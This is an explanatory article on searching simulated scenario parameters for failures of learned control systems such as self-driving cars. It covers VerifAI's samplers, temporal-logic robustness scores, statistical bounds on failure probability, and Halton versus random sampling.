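# Search strategies for finding failures of learned systems in simulated scenarios

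## What does it mean to search for failures over meaningful scenario parameters?

Falsification is the search for a situation in which a system breaks a precisely stated requirement. Engineers use it on control systems such as automatic transmissions by running a computer model of the machine with different inputs until one run breaks the requirement. The input that causes the failure is called a counterexample. From 2017 on, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the technique to learned systems, which have at least one component trained from data. A car that relies on a neural network to interpret camera images is one example. The group's open-source toolkit, VerifAI, now offers half a dozen ways of choosing which situation to simulate next.

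### A broken-down car behind three cones

*VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduces its toolkit with a small driving scene. A disabled car blocks the lane, with traffic cones in front of it. The test car follows its lane using ordinary, non-learned line detection, while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones from the camera image. When the estimate drops below 15 metres, the car changes lanes, then resumes lane-following. The car must keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot while changing lanes.

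Whether it manages this depends on details of the scene. VerifAI's *Basic Usage*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, gives ranges for them, as bare numbers without units:

| Parameter | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Starting position of the test car | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Cruising speed | 10 to 20 |
| Reaction time | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Colour of the broken car (three numbers) | 0.5 to 1; 0.25 to 0.75; 0 to 0.5 |
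| Rotation of the broken car | 5.70 to 6.28 |
| Shift in the cones' position (three numbers) | −0.25 to 0.25 each |
| Three further cone settings | one of five categories each |

VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* explains that the reaction time is included because the network's signal represents a warning to a human driver, who needs a moment to respond. All of these are semantic parameters, which are quantities with a meaning in the world. The feature space is the set of all their allowed combinations, and each point in it specifies one scene. Here a point consists of 13 values, ten continuous and three categorical. A grid with only ten steps for each continuous value would contain more than a trillion scenes, too many to try.

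The search found a crash. Both the published paper and the preprint by Dreossi and colleagues attribute it to the broken car being orange, like the cones in front of it. In the published paper, the network detected the car instead of the cones, so the lane change began too early and remained incomplete. But in the preprint, the network missed the cones and the lane change started too late.

### Why the search does not run over pixels

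The network receives the scene as pixels, so a tester could also search for images that fool it. Research on adversarial examples does this by making small, often imperceptible changes to an image until a network misclassifies it. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argued in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that this is usually the wrong place to start when testing a whole vehicle.

One reason to search over scenario parameters rather than pixels is the number of possible images. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, which makes 256^1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits. Almost all of them are noise that no camera on a road would record. Changing a scenario parameter, such as a car's colour or parking it half a metre further left, produces a scene that a driver may well meet.

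A wrong label also doesn't always cause an accident. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia tested an image classifier for an emergency braking system by moving another car nearer or further away, shifting it sideways and changing the brightness of the picture. The classifier got several images wrong, including one in which the other car was too far away to be a hazard. In another, the other car was slightly on the wrong side of the road, and near enough that the error could bring the test car too close to it. To tell such cases apart, a tester has to run the classifier together with the brakes, the car and the road.

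Nobody knows how to write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the picture contains a traffic cone, but it is easy to write a requirement that the car stay at least a given distance from the cones. VerifAI therefore applies the requirement to the closed loop, in which the car's actions change what the camera records next, rather than to the network alone.

A search over semantic parameters can only find failures that those parameters can produce. If rain is not among them, no number of simulations will turn up a failure that needs rain. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia still consider pixel changes worth studying where an attacker might tamper with the input, and argue only about what deserves priority.

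### The falsification loop

To set up a search, the user supplies a model of the system, a feature space and a requirement. The user can build the feature space from ranges and lists, as in the table above, or write it in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes that can also make some scenes more probable than others. The search then repeats the same cycle:

1. The sampler, the procedure that chooses what to simulate, picks a point in the feature space: a cruising speed of 17, a reaction time of 0.9, an orange car and so on.
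2. VerifAI sends these values to the simulator, which runs as a separate program, and the simulator sets up the scene.
3. The simulator plays the scene through. At each step it renders a camera image, the network estimates the distance, the controller steers or brakes, and the simulator moves the car. This yields a trace, a record of positions, speeds and other quantities over time.
4. The monitor, a small program that encodes the requirement, computes a score from the trace.
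5. If the score shows a violation, VerifAI enters the point in an error table. It can keep the harmless points in a second table.
6. The sampler picks the next point.

The cycle stops when it reaches a maximum number of simulations or a time limit. The error table has one row for each counterexample and one column for each parameter, so a tester can look for values that recur across failures. For example, if most rows contain an orange car, the tester would investigate colour.

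The sampler doesn't need to know what happens inside the simulator or the network. It supplies parameter values and gets a score back. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term black box for a system whose inner model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Analysts can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but networks with millions of weights are generally too large for that. Treating the simulator as a black box too lets the same search work with whatever simulator a company already uses. But when a black-box search finds no failure, one may still exist, whereas formal verification, where feasible, can prove that none does.

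It also means that every piece of information requires a simulation. A run of the cone scene covers about 16 seconds of simulated time but can take longer than that to complete because of the rendering and the calls to the network. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, report that one simulation takes a minute or more for some scenarios. At a minute each, a thousand simulations take almost 17 hours. Some industrial models need hours for a single run. By comparison, a sampler usually takes little time to pick a point. Running five simulators in parallel let Viswanadha and colleagues complete roughly three to five times as many simulations in the same period. This shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of simulations a search needs, which depends on the sampler.

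### "Always", "eventually" and robustness

Step 4 needs a requirement that a program can evaluate. Testers write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. VerifAI accepts metric temporal logic (MTL), which puts time limits on words such as "always" and "eventually". Many other tools use signal temporal logic (STL), which builds its formulas from inequalities over measured quantities, such as "distance ≥ 5". "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment of a time window, and "eventually" means that it holds at least once. In examples from Corso and colleagues, a vehicle must eventually, within 100 seconds, come within 10 feet of its goal, and two aircraft must always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically.

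Read in the ordinary way, such a formula is true or false for a given trace. That is enough to recognise a counterexample but gives little help in looking for one, because a run that misses the cones by a hand's breadth and a run that misses them by a whole lane both come out as "true". Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, gave MTL a graded reading instead, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed the idea for real-valued signals. The resulting number is the robustness of the trace, usually written ρ. It is positive when the requirement holds and negative when the trace violates it, and its size gives the margin. A few rules suffice to compute it:

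| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ 5 | distance − 5 |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| always A | the minimum of A's robustness over the time window |
| eventually A | the maximum of A's robustness over the time window |

Suppose the requirement is that the car always stay at least 5 metres away from an obstacle, and a simulation records the distance once a second:

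| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 14 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Distance − 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the bottom row, so ρ = 1 and the car passed with a metre to spare. If the distance at 2 seconds had been 4.6 metres, the row would have been 9, 4, −0.4, 2.5, 6, giving ρ = −0.4 and making the trace a counterexample. A second requirement might be that the car is eventually at least 8 metres clear, in at least one of the last two readings. The margins there are 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 and 11 − 8 = 3, and "eventually" takes the maximum, 3. Joining the two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of 1 and 3, so the original trace still scores 1.

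Five readings are too few for a real test, since the car could dip below 5 metres between two of them. The benchmark models in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between falsification tools, use a step of a hundredth of a second.

Robustness turns falsification into a minimisation problem, in which the search tries to make ρ(x) as small as possible over all points x in the feature space and stops once it is negative. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. With full throttle early on and none later, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, and ρ is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, and ρ is about −0.2. A true-or-false verdict would not distinguish the near miss from the harmless runs. The robustness score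 identifies it as a good place to search further, but the score can also mislead a search because it depends only on the worst moment.

### Passive and active samplers

Samplers differ in whether they use that score to choose points. A passive sampler ignores the results of earlier simulations, so it uses the monitor only to sort points into tables. An active sampler uses earlier results to choose the next point, so it needs the monitor to guide the search.

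Scenic's documentation gives an example with one parameter, a car's position between 5 and 15. By default, VerifAI's Halton sampler covers this range evenly, regardless of the simulation results. If the user switches to cross-entropy sampling and feeds back a score after each scene, the positions begin to concentrate in part of the range.

VerifAI's passive samplers are:

- **Uniform random:** every allowed value is equally likely at each draw.
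- **Halton:** a fixed sequence of points that fills the space evenly.

Its active samplers are:

- **Cross-entropy:** cuts each parameter's range into buckets and draws more often from those that have produced failures.
- **Simulated annealing:** moves step by step towards lower scores, with an occasional step in the wrong direction.
- **Bayesian optimization:** fits a cheap predictive model to past scores and simulates the point that looks most worthwhile.
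- **Multi-armed bandit:** also works with buckets, but gives extra weight to those it has seldom tried.

The 2019 paper classifies simulated annealing as passive, while *Search Techniques*, in VerifAI's documentation, lists it as active. The active label fits better, because annealing compares the score of a new point with that of an earlier one before it moves. Viswanadha and colleagues later added the bandit sampler.

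### Three ways to measure efficiency

The most common measure of a search strategy is the number of simulations needed to find the first counterexample. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this sample efficiency and treat the number of simulations as the main quantity to minimize in falsification. This measure suits a tester who wants to know quickly whether a design has any flaw.

Most samplers involve chance, however, so a single search may succeed by luck. Testers therefore repeat the search and report the falsification rate, the share of searches that find a counterexample within the budget. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) gave each tool ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. They averaged the number of simulations over successful attempts only, so the average means little without the falsification rate.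 On one gear-shifting requirement, uniform random sampling succeeded in only one of ten attempts, on the 923rd simulation, so its reported average is 923. Including the nine failed attempts at their full budget, finding that one counterexample took more than 14,000 simulations.

A developer who wants to repair the system needs more than one counterexample, so a search should be judged by how many it finds within its budget and how much they vary. A sampler that discovers the orange car and then returns a hundred slightly different orange cars has found many counterexamples but only one flaw. Dreossi and colleagues observed that active samplers efficiently produce counterexamples that resemble each other, while passive samplers are better suited to producing diverse sets. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for judging driving tests, counts distinct failure modes as well as valid failures because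 it treats a high yield without coverage as a possible sign of overfitting to one narrow type of failure.

A method that finds failures faster does not always find more varied ones. *SimFusion* (2026), a testing method that mixes simulators of different levels of detail, took 62 seconds on average per confirmed failure, while a rival that used a predictive model took 99, including training time for both. SimFusion's failures were also more varied in most scenarios, but in an emergency-braking scenario the rival's failures had higher entropy, one of the study's two measures of variety.

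## How many simulations does random sampling need, and what does finding nothing prove?

Uniform random sampling is the simplest of VerifAI's samplers, and its performance is easy to calculate by hand. That performance depends on the failure probability p, the chance that a randomly drawn parameter setting is a counterexample. When all parameters are continuous, p is also the fraction of the feature space's volume that counterexamples occupy.

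### The wait for the first counterexample

Random sampling is like rolling a die until it shows a six. Let W be the average number of simulations up to and including the first counterexample. The tester always runs one simulation. With probability p, it produces a counterexample and the search ends. With probability 1 − p, the tester needs another W simulations on average, because earlier draws don't affect later ones. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

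The average is a poor basis for a budget, because the wait varies about as much as its own mean. The chance that N draws in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one counterexample is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A tester who wants this chance to reach 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of missing out, needs

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and when p is small the formula comes to roughly 3/p.

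A test by Dreossi and colleagues provides an example value of p. They trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, using 100,000 practice episodes. Then they varied four parameters: the cart's starting position and rotation, and the pole's mass and length. A run failed if the cart moved too far or the pole leaned too far, with limits close to the 2.4 metres and 12 degrees used in training. Of 1,000 settings, 38 failed. According to a figure caption, the settings were randomly sampled, but according to the main text, the training reward guided the sampler. If the caption is right, p is about 0.038.

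The average wait is then 1/0.038, or about 26 simulations. Half of all searches would succeed within 18, but one in twenty would still have nothing after 77. The table gives the same figures for rarer failures:

| p | Average wait | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.038 (cart-pole) | 26 | 18 | 78 | 119 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

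At a minute per simulation, 78 runs take a little over an hour and 2,995 take two days. The cart-pole figures are approximate, because even 1,000 random runs only narrow p to between about 2.5% and 5%. The true average wait could be anywhere from 20 to 40 runs.

### Why the number of parameters drops out

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters, because all that matters about each simulation is whether it fails. The arithmetic is the same for four parameters as for four hundred. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, cite this as an advantage of random methods for testing control systems. A grid with ten steps per parameter, by contrast, needs ten times as many simulations for each parameter added.

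The number of parameters can still matter by changing p. Adding one that doesn't affect the failure leaves p unchanged. But if a failure requires each of three parameters to fall within a particular tenth of its range, p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and a fourth such condition makes it 0.0001. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, call this multiplicative rarity and illustrate it with a tractor pulling a trailer. Their specification is that the vehicle never reaches a goal area, so a counterexample is a successful parking manoeuvre. Only a narrow set of steering and speed inputs brings the vehicle near the goal, and only a fraction of those leave both tractor and trailer at the right angle. If one input in 100 met the first condition and one in 50 of those met the second, random sampling would need an average of 5,000 simulations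 to find a counterexample.

Finding the worst possible score is harder than finding a bad one. Random sampling needs the same number of draws to hit the worst 1% of the feature space in any number of dimensions. But Bai and colleagues find that the number of draws needed to guarantee a score within a fixed distance of the true minimum grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Points that close to the minimum may occupy a smaller share of the space with each added parameter.

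### What an empty search shows

Suppose 1,500 random simulations all satisfy the specification. If the failure probability p were 0.2%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.998^1500, or about 5%, and it would be lower for any larger p. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.2%.

If no run fails, the highest failure rate compatible with that result is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this rule to Hanley and recommend it, for series of more than 30 cases, to surgeons reporting no deaths with new endoscopic procedures. For example, 60 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 5%.

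The 95% confidence level means that if p is really above 0.2%, at most one search in twenty will find no failures and so give false assurance. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.2%. A tester who wants to make that kind of statement needs the Bayesian approach, which starts from an assumption about which values of p were plausible before testing. If the tester assumes all values were equally plausible, the limit after 1,500 runs without a failure is again about 0.2%.

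The choice of formula matters more. For the case without failures, Corso and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that also works when some runs fail. After 1,500 runs without a failure, it shows only that p is below 3.5%, a limit about 17 times higher than the exact calculation gives.

With the same number of runs, a tester who has recorded robustness scores can also bound the share of the feature space that would score worse than the worst run seen. Tempo, Bai and their co-workers proved this result, which appears in Tempo, Bai and Dabbene's *Probabilistic robustness analysis*. For example, if the closest of 1,500 random runs passed the cones with 1.2 metres to spare, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.2% of the feature space leaves a smaller margin.

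Finding no failures doesn't prove that there are none. To put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure probability p, a tester would need three million simulated runs without a failure, which would take almost six years at a minute each.

### Why the bound doesn't carry over to active search

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) applies the same formula under this assumption and allows the distribution to be unknown. The system must also stay the same, since a software update halfway through can change p. The calculation still holds if the simulator itself is random, because p then accounts for randomness in both the choice of scenario and the simulation.

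An active sampler violates both conditions by design, because its draws depend on earlier results and their distribution shifts as it learns. If a search finds scenes in which the car passes close to the cones and spends most of its 1,500 simulations there without producing a violation, counterexamples could still fill 5% of the feature space elsewhere.

Falsification methods find failures quickly because they sample selectively, but for the same reason nobody knows what to conclude when they find none. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) see this as a major obstacle to using falsification in certification. Their method, *Part-X*, divides the feature space into regions, fits a separate predictive model in each, and keeps splitting a region until the model can classify it as safe or failing. This gives an estimate of how much of the space fails, but the estimate relies on the fitted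 models. A simpler remedy is to set aside some of the simulations for independent random draws and calculate the bound from those alone.

Active search also distorts the count when it does find failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses the share of simulations that fail to judge how well a method falsifies, and reports the estimated failure probability separately. The distinction matters for the cart-pole test, where it is unclear whether the reward guided the sampler. If it did, 3.8% measures the search rather than the controller. If the guidance also helped, p is lower than 3.8%, and a random search would need more than 26 runs on average to find a failure.

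### Uniform and realistic failure probabilities

Even with independent draws, p depends on the distribution they come from. *Probabilistic Approach for Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2005) tests a simple adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a set distance. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres apart, when the leading car brakes to a standstill. The controller can't brake harder than 2.5 m/s², so the driver has to step in whenever the leading car slows at more than about 3 m/s².

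When the researchers drew the leading car's braking uniformly between 0 and 10 m/s², p was about 70%. They then drew its acceleration from a bell curve centred on zero, which roughly matched field measurements, and p fell to about 2%. The controller and the point at which it fails were the same in both tests, but a random search would find a failure almost immediately in the first test and after about 45 simulations in the second.

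The failure probability p depends on the distribution used for sampling. Bai and colleagues note that a distribution that avoids all failures gives p = 0, and one that covers only failures gives p = 1. They argue that p is meaningless without a reason for choosing the distribution. Their reason for choosing the uniform distribution is that, if a tester knows only that the score changes no faster than some limit, no other smooth distribution guarantees getting close to the worst score with fewer samples. This justifies uniform sampling as a way to search for failures, but a p of 0.2% under it doesn't measure how often a car will fail on the road, because the failing scenes may be everyday traffic or something that happens once in a decade.

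### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the failure most likely to occur in practice, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification can stop after one counterexample, whereas estimating the probability requires many.

In Gietelink and colleagues' comparison, estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 99% confidence takes 26,492 simulations, but hitting a set that makes up 1% of the space at least once takes only 459 at the same confidence. The first figure comes from the Chernoff bound, N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The bound is conservative. In the cruise-control test with realistic braking, the researchers ran 500 batches of 100 simulations, and 490 of the estimates fell within three percentage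 points of the truth. Under the bound, that precision would require 2,559 simulations per batch.

Still, an error of three percentage points is larger than the 2% they were estimating. For rare failures, the error relative to p is what matters, and it depends on how many failures the tester has seen. Estimating p to within a tenth of its true value at 95% confidence takes nearly 400 failures. At p = 0.001, that means nearly 400,000 random simulations, compared with 2,995 to be 95% sure of finding at least one failure.

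Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed. The tester draws dangerous settings more often, then multiplies each failure by the ratio of its realistic probability to the probability with which it was drawn. The average of these weighted results is an unbiased estimate of p. When Gietelink and colleagues shifted their draws towards hard braking, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 3.5. Guided draws can therefore give a valid estimate of p, but only if the tester knows how likely each draw was.

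A model that predicts which scenarios are dangerous can help both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo tested this in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), using 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, 1% of which led to a near-accident in simulation. They used the equivalent of 50 full simulations to fit a model that predicts how close each stretch comes to a collision. They then drew about 2,250 stretches at random and about 2,250 weighted by the model's predictions. The random draws found 4.8% of the near-accidents, about what one would expect from simulating a twentieth of the data, while the weighted draws found 51%. Weighting also made the variance of the estimated rate about 16 times smaller. The model needs a graded measure such as time to collision, and the researchers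 name purely pass-or-fail results as a limitation.

### When guidance can pay

At the cart-pole's failure probability, even the best possible guided search could save only 25 simulations on average, which hardly justifies setting it up. At a failure probability of 0.001, it could save an average of 999.

How much of that a search gains depends on the score. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues analyse a sampler that takes a basic distribution and gives each scenario extra weight according to a score meant to be higher for more failure-like scenarios, such as robustness with its sign reversed. Let F be the average weight of the failing scenarios and H that of the harmless ones. The chance that a draw fails becomes

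pF / (pF + (1 − p)H),

which is greater than p exactly when F is greater than H. Suppose p is 0.001. If failures get ten times the weight of harmless scenarios on average, the chance rises to almost 1% and the average wait drops from 1,000 simulations to about 100. If they get half the weight, the wait doubles to about 2,000, and the tester would have done better to draw at random. The score doesn't have to separate the two groups perfectly. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues prove that the failure rate rises as long as failing scenarios tend to score higher than harmless ones.

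The proof assumes the score is given, but a search for rare failures has to learn where to look from runs that are nearly all harmless. Those runs help only if their robustness falls as the settings approach a failure. If every harmless run scores the same, an active sampler has no information about where to look until it hits the first counterexample by chance.

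## When do evenly spread sequences such as Halton's beat random draws?

A tester who has no scores to guide the search towards a failure can still try to improve on random draws by spreading simulations evenly over the feature space. VerifAI's Halton sampler does this with a fixed list of points, in which new points fall into the gaps between earlier ones.

### Building the sequence digit by digit

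Number the simulations 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the first parameter, write the number in base 2, reverse its digits and put them behind a point. The number 4, for example, is 100 in base 2, which becomes 0.001, or 1/8. For the second parameter, do the same in base 3, where 4 is 11 and becomes 0.11, or 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. Stretching these fractions over the parameters' ranges gives the scenes. Here are the first five for two parameters of the cone scene, cruising speed (10 to 20) and reaction time (0.7 to 1.0):

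| Simulation | In base 2 | First coordinate | In base 3 | Second coordinate | Speed | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 = 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 = 1/3 | 15 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 = 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 = 2/3 | 12.5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 = 3/4 | 10 | 0.01 = 1/9 | 17.5 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 = 1/8 | 11 | 0.11 = 4/9 | 11.25 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 = 5/8 | 12 | 0.21 = 7/9 | 16.25 | 0.93 |

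Many programs start from 0 instead, which adds a point in the corner where every parameter has its lowest value.

The points spread out because the last digit of the simulation's number becomes the first digit of the fraction. Even-numbered simulations fall in the lower half of the speed range and odd-numbered ones in the upper half, while the reaction times cycle through the thirds of their range. Since 2 and 3 share no factor, any six consecutive simulations cover all six combinations of half and third. Any 36 consecutive simulations put one scene in each cell of a finer four-by-nine grid. Each further parameter uses the next prime number as its base (5, 7, 11 and so on).

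An ordinary grid is also evenly spread, but it wastes simulations when there are many parameters. A 64-point grid over six parameters has only two values for each. Hickernell, Kirk and Sorokin (2025) point out in *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods* that such a grid has only four distinct points in any two of the parameters. To test three values of each parameter, the tester has to discard the old points and run 729 new ones. With a Halton sequence, the tester can stop or continue after any number of points.

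### Why random draws leave gaps

Random draws are independent, so two of them can test almost the same scene. If a tester divides the feature space into 100 equal cells and makes 100 random draws, on average 37 cells stay empty and 26 receive two or more. Reaching every cell takes about 519 draws on average.

Now suppose the counterexamples fill one of the 100 cells, and the tester doesn't know which. Random draws need 100 simulations on average to hit it, and 299 for a 95% chance. A sequence that visits each cell once needs about 50 on average and never more than 100. No other order of visits has a lower average, because each simulation checks only one cell. In this idealised case, even spreading halves the average search and shortens the longest searches by much more.

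The advantage depends on counterexamples lying close together. If they were isolated points scattered over the space, a tester would learn nothing about nearby scenarios from a harmless run and would have no reason to try a different part of the space next. In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) cite several independent observations that the inputs on which software fails tend to form connected regions, more often blocks or strips than scattered points. Adaptive random testing builds on this by drawing a few random candidates and running the one farthest from all earlier tests. Despite its name, the basic version uses only the positions of earlier tests, not their results, so it is closer to Halton sampling than to an active search.

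### Discrepancy and the largest empty box

Star discrepancy measures how evenly a set of points is spread. With every parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is the largest difference between the share of points inside a box and the box's volume, among all boxes with one corner at the origin. Two of the five points in the table have both coordinates at or below 1/2. That puts 40% of the points in 25% of the area, so the star discrepancy is at least 0.15.

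A low discrepancy helps most when estimating averages, such as the share of the feature space that fails. With n random draws, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. The Halton sequence's discrepancy shrinks at least as fast as (log n)^d/n, where d is the number of parameters. This is close to 1/n for small d and large n. However, Owen (2017), in *A randomized Halton algorithm in R*, warns that even a modest d can make the logarithm dominate at practical sample sizes. With four parameters and 1,000 simulations, the expression is about 2.3, even though a discrepancy can never exceed 1. Actual errors are usually far smaller than this worst case, particularly for quantities that change smoothly, unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, which jumps at the edge of the failure region.

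For finding a counterexample, the size of the gaps matters more. Dispersion is the volume of the largest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains no point. If the counterexamples fill a box of this kind with a volume larger than the dispersion, at least one simulation must hit it. This guarantee is certain, unlike a confidence level, which leaves some chance of missing the box.

No arrangement of n points can push the dispersion below 1/(n + 1), because cutting the space at each point produces at most n + 1 empty slabs, and the largest has at least the average volume. Dumitrescu and Jiang (2009), in *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points*, proved that a close relative of the Halton sequence stays within a constant factor of this limit for any fixed number of parameters. Random draws fall further behind the limit as n grows, because their average dispersion is at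 least about log(n)/n when n is large, according to Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019) in *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*. At 1,000 simulations the logarithm is only about 7, so the advantage of even spreading is modest.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks when the failure region isn't box-shaped. Suppose a collision happens only if two parameters nearly match, and the failures form a diagonal strip covering 5% of the square. The largest upright box that fits inside the strip covers only 0.06% of the square, so the guarantee of hitting the strip is no stronger than for a box with about an eightieth of its area.

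### How the guarantee weakens with more parameters

Dumitrescu and Jiang's theorem concerns the Halton–Hammersley set, for which the tester fixes n in advance, spaces the first parameter evenly and uses the Halton construction for the rest. The largest empty box is then smaller than

2^(d−1) × (the product of the first d − 1 primes) / n.

The proof shrinks any given box to one whose edges line up with the digits, which costs a factor of up to twice the prime for each parameter after the first. A box aligned in this way has to contain a point if it is long enough in the first parameter. These factors multiply, so the constant grows extremely fast. The table shows how many simulations are enough to leave no empty box of 1% of the feature space. For random draws, it uses the upper bound of Hinrichs and colleagues, which refers to the average size of the largest gap:

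| Parameters | Halton–Hammersley points (certain) | Random draws (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 336,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 11 trillion | 100,000 |

With five or more parameters, random draws have the better proven bound. The cone scene has ten continuous parameters, and running 11 trillion simulations of it is impractical. For the ordinary Halton sequence, the same argument requires one more prime. This moves each figure up a row, so two parameters already take 2,400 points.

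These numbers are sufficient but usually far higher than necessary. For 100 Halton points over two parameters, the argument allows an empty box of up to 24% of the space, but Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) measured only 4.1% in *Paracosm*, a framework for testing self-driving software. The table is also for a harder task than most testers face, which is to leave no large gap anywhere. A tester needs only 299 random draws for a 95% chance of hitting one particular failure region that covers 1% of the space.

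Some loss is unavoidable because the largest gap left by any set of points has a lower limit that rises with the number of parameters, as Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf (2015) proved in *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set*. But if a failure depends on only two of ten parameters, the gaps in the other eight don't matter, and the points are as good as a two-parameter sequence in the same bases. Small bases give the smallest gaps, so *Gain coefficients for scrambled Halton points* (2023) recommends assigning the most important inputs to the first coordinates, which use the smallest bases, though the tester has to know which inputs those are.

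### Why later coordinates rise together

Large bases cause a second problem. With ten parameters, the ninth uses base 23 and the tenth base 29. For the first 22 simulations, the simulation number k is a single digit in both bases, so the two coordinates are k/23 and k/29, and the points all lie on one rising line.

Suppose a failure occurs only when the ninth parameter is in the top fifth of its range and the tenth is in the bottom fifth. Such settings make up 4% of the space, so random draws find one after 25 simulations on average. The Halton sequence first reaches this corner at simulation 88, and fewer than 3% of random searches would take that long.

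*Low discrepancy sequences* (2015) shows the same pattern in the first 100 points of the seventh and eighth coordinates, which use bases 17 and 19. Skipping the first 20 points is a poor fix because pairs of larger primes show the pattern for longer. Adding one random shift to all points doesn't help either because, as Owen notes, it only moves the line.

Scrambling the digits breaks the line. For base 23, the tester shuffles the digits 0 to 22 and replaces each digit with its counterpart in the shuffled list before computing the fraction. Any 23 consecutive simulations still land in 23 different slices of the range, but in an order unrelated to that of the tenth parameter. Owen's program uses random shuffles. Another program, which uses carefully tuned shuffles, was 12 to 24% more efficient in tests on estimating averages.

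Sobol sequences avoid large bases by using base 2 for every parameter. They mix the binary digits of each simulation's index differently for each parameter, and they work best when the number of simulations is a power of two. Hickernell and colleagues give a small example of this type of construction, with eight points over three parameters. When repeated halving divides the cube into boxes, every box with a quarter of the volume contains exactly two points, but at least one box with an eighth of the volume contains two points and its neighbour none. Sobol sequences also weaken with more parameters, because their discrepancy takes more simulations to approach the 1/n rate.

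### Two driving tests

Majumdar and colleagues compared random and Halton sampling in a scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian steps onto a straight road when the car comes within a set distance, between 30 and 60 metres, and crosses at a set speed, between 2 and 10 m/s. A neural network drives the car from camera images. The researchers had trained it on 403 samples in which pedestrians always walked at 1 m/s.

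Each strategy had 100 simulations. Four of the six strategies spent 85 of these on random or Halton points and the last 15 on a local search around the five best-scoring ones, looking either for faster collisions or for new failures near close calls:

| Strategy | Largest empty rectangle | Collisions | Fastest collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.2% | 7 | 10.5 m/s |
| Halton | 4.1% | 10 | 11.3 m/s |
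| Random, then faster collisions | 10.9% | 13 | 11.1 m/s |
| Halton, then faster collisions | 4.3% | 20 | 11.9 m/s |
| Random, then close calls | 12.6% | 13 | 10.5 m/s |
| Halton, then close calls | 4.3% | 13 | 11.4 m/s |

Halton sampling clearly left smaller gaps. Its lead of three collisions is weaker evidence of an advantage, because if 10% of the space fails, about one random search in five finds seven collisions or fewer. The 20 collisions in the fourth row came partly from searching repeatedly around settings that had already failed.

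A second comparison used wider ranges, 0.5 to 10 m/s and 5 to 60 metres:

| Simulations | Largest empty rectangle, random | Largest empty rectangle, Halton | Collisions, random | Collisions, Halton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 10.5% | 4.1% | 6 | 8 |
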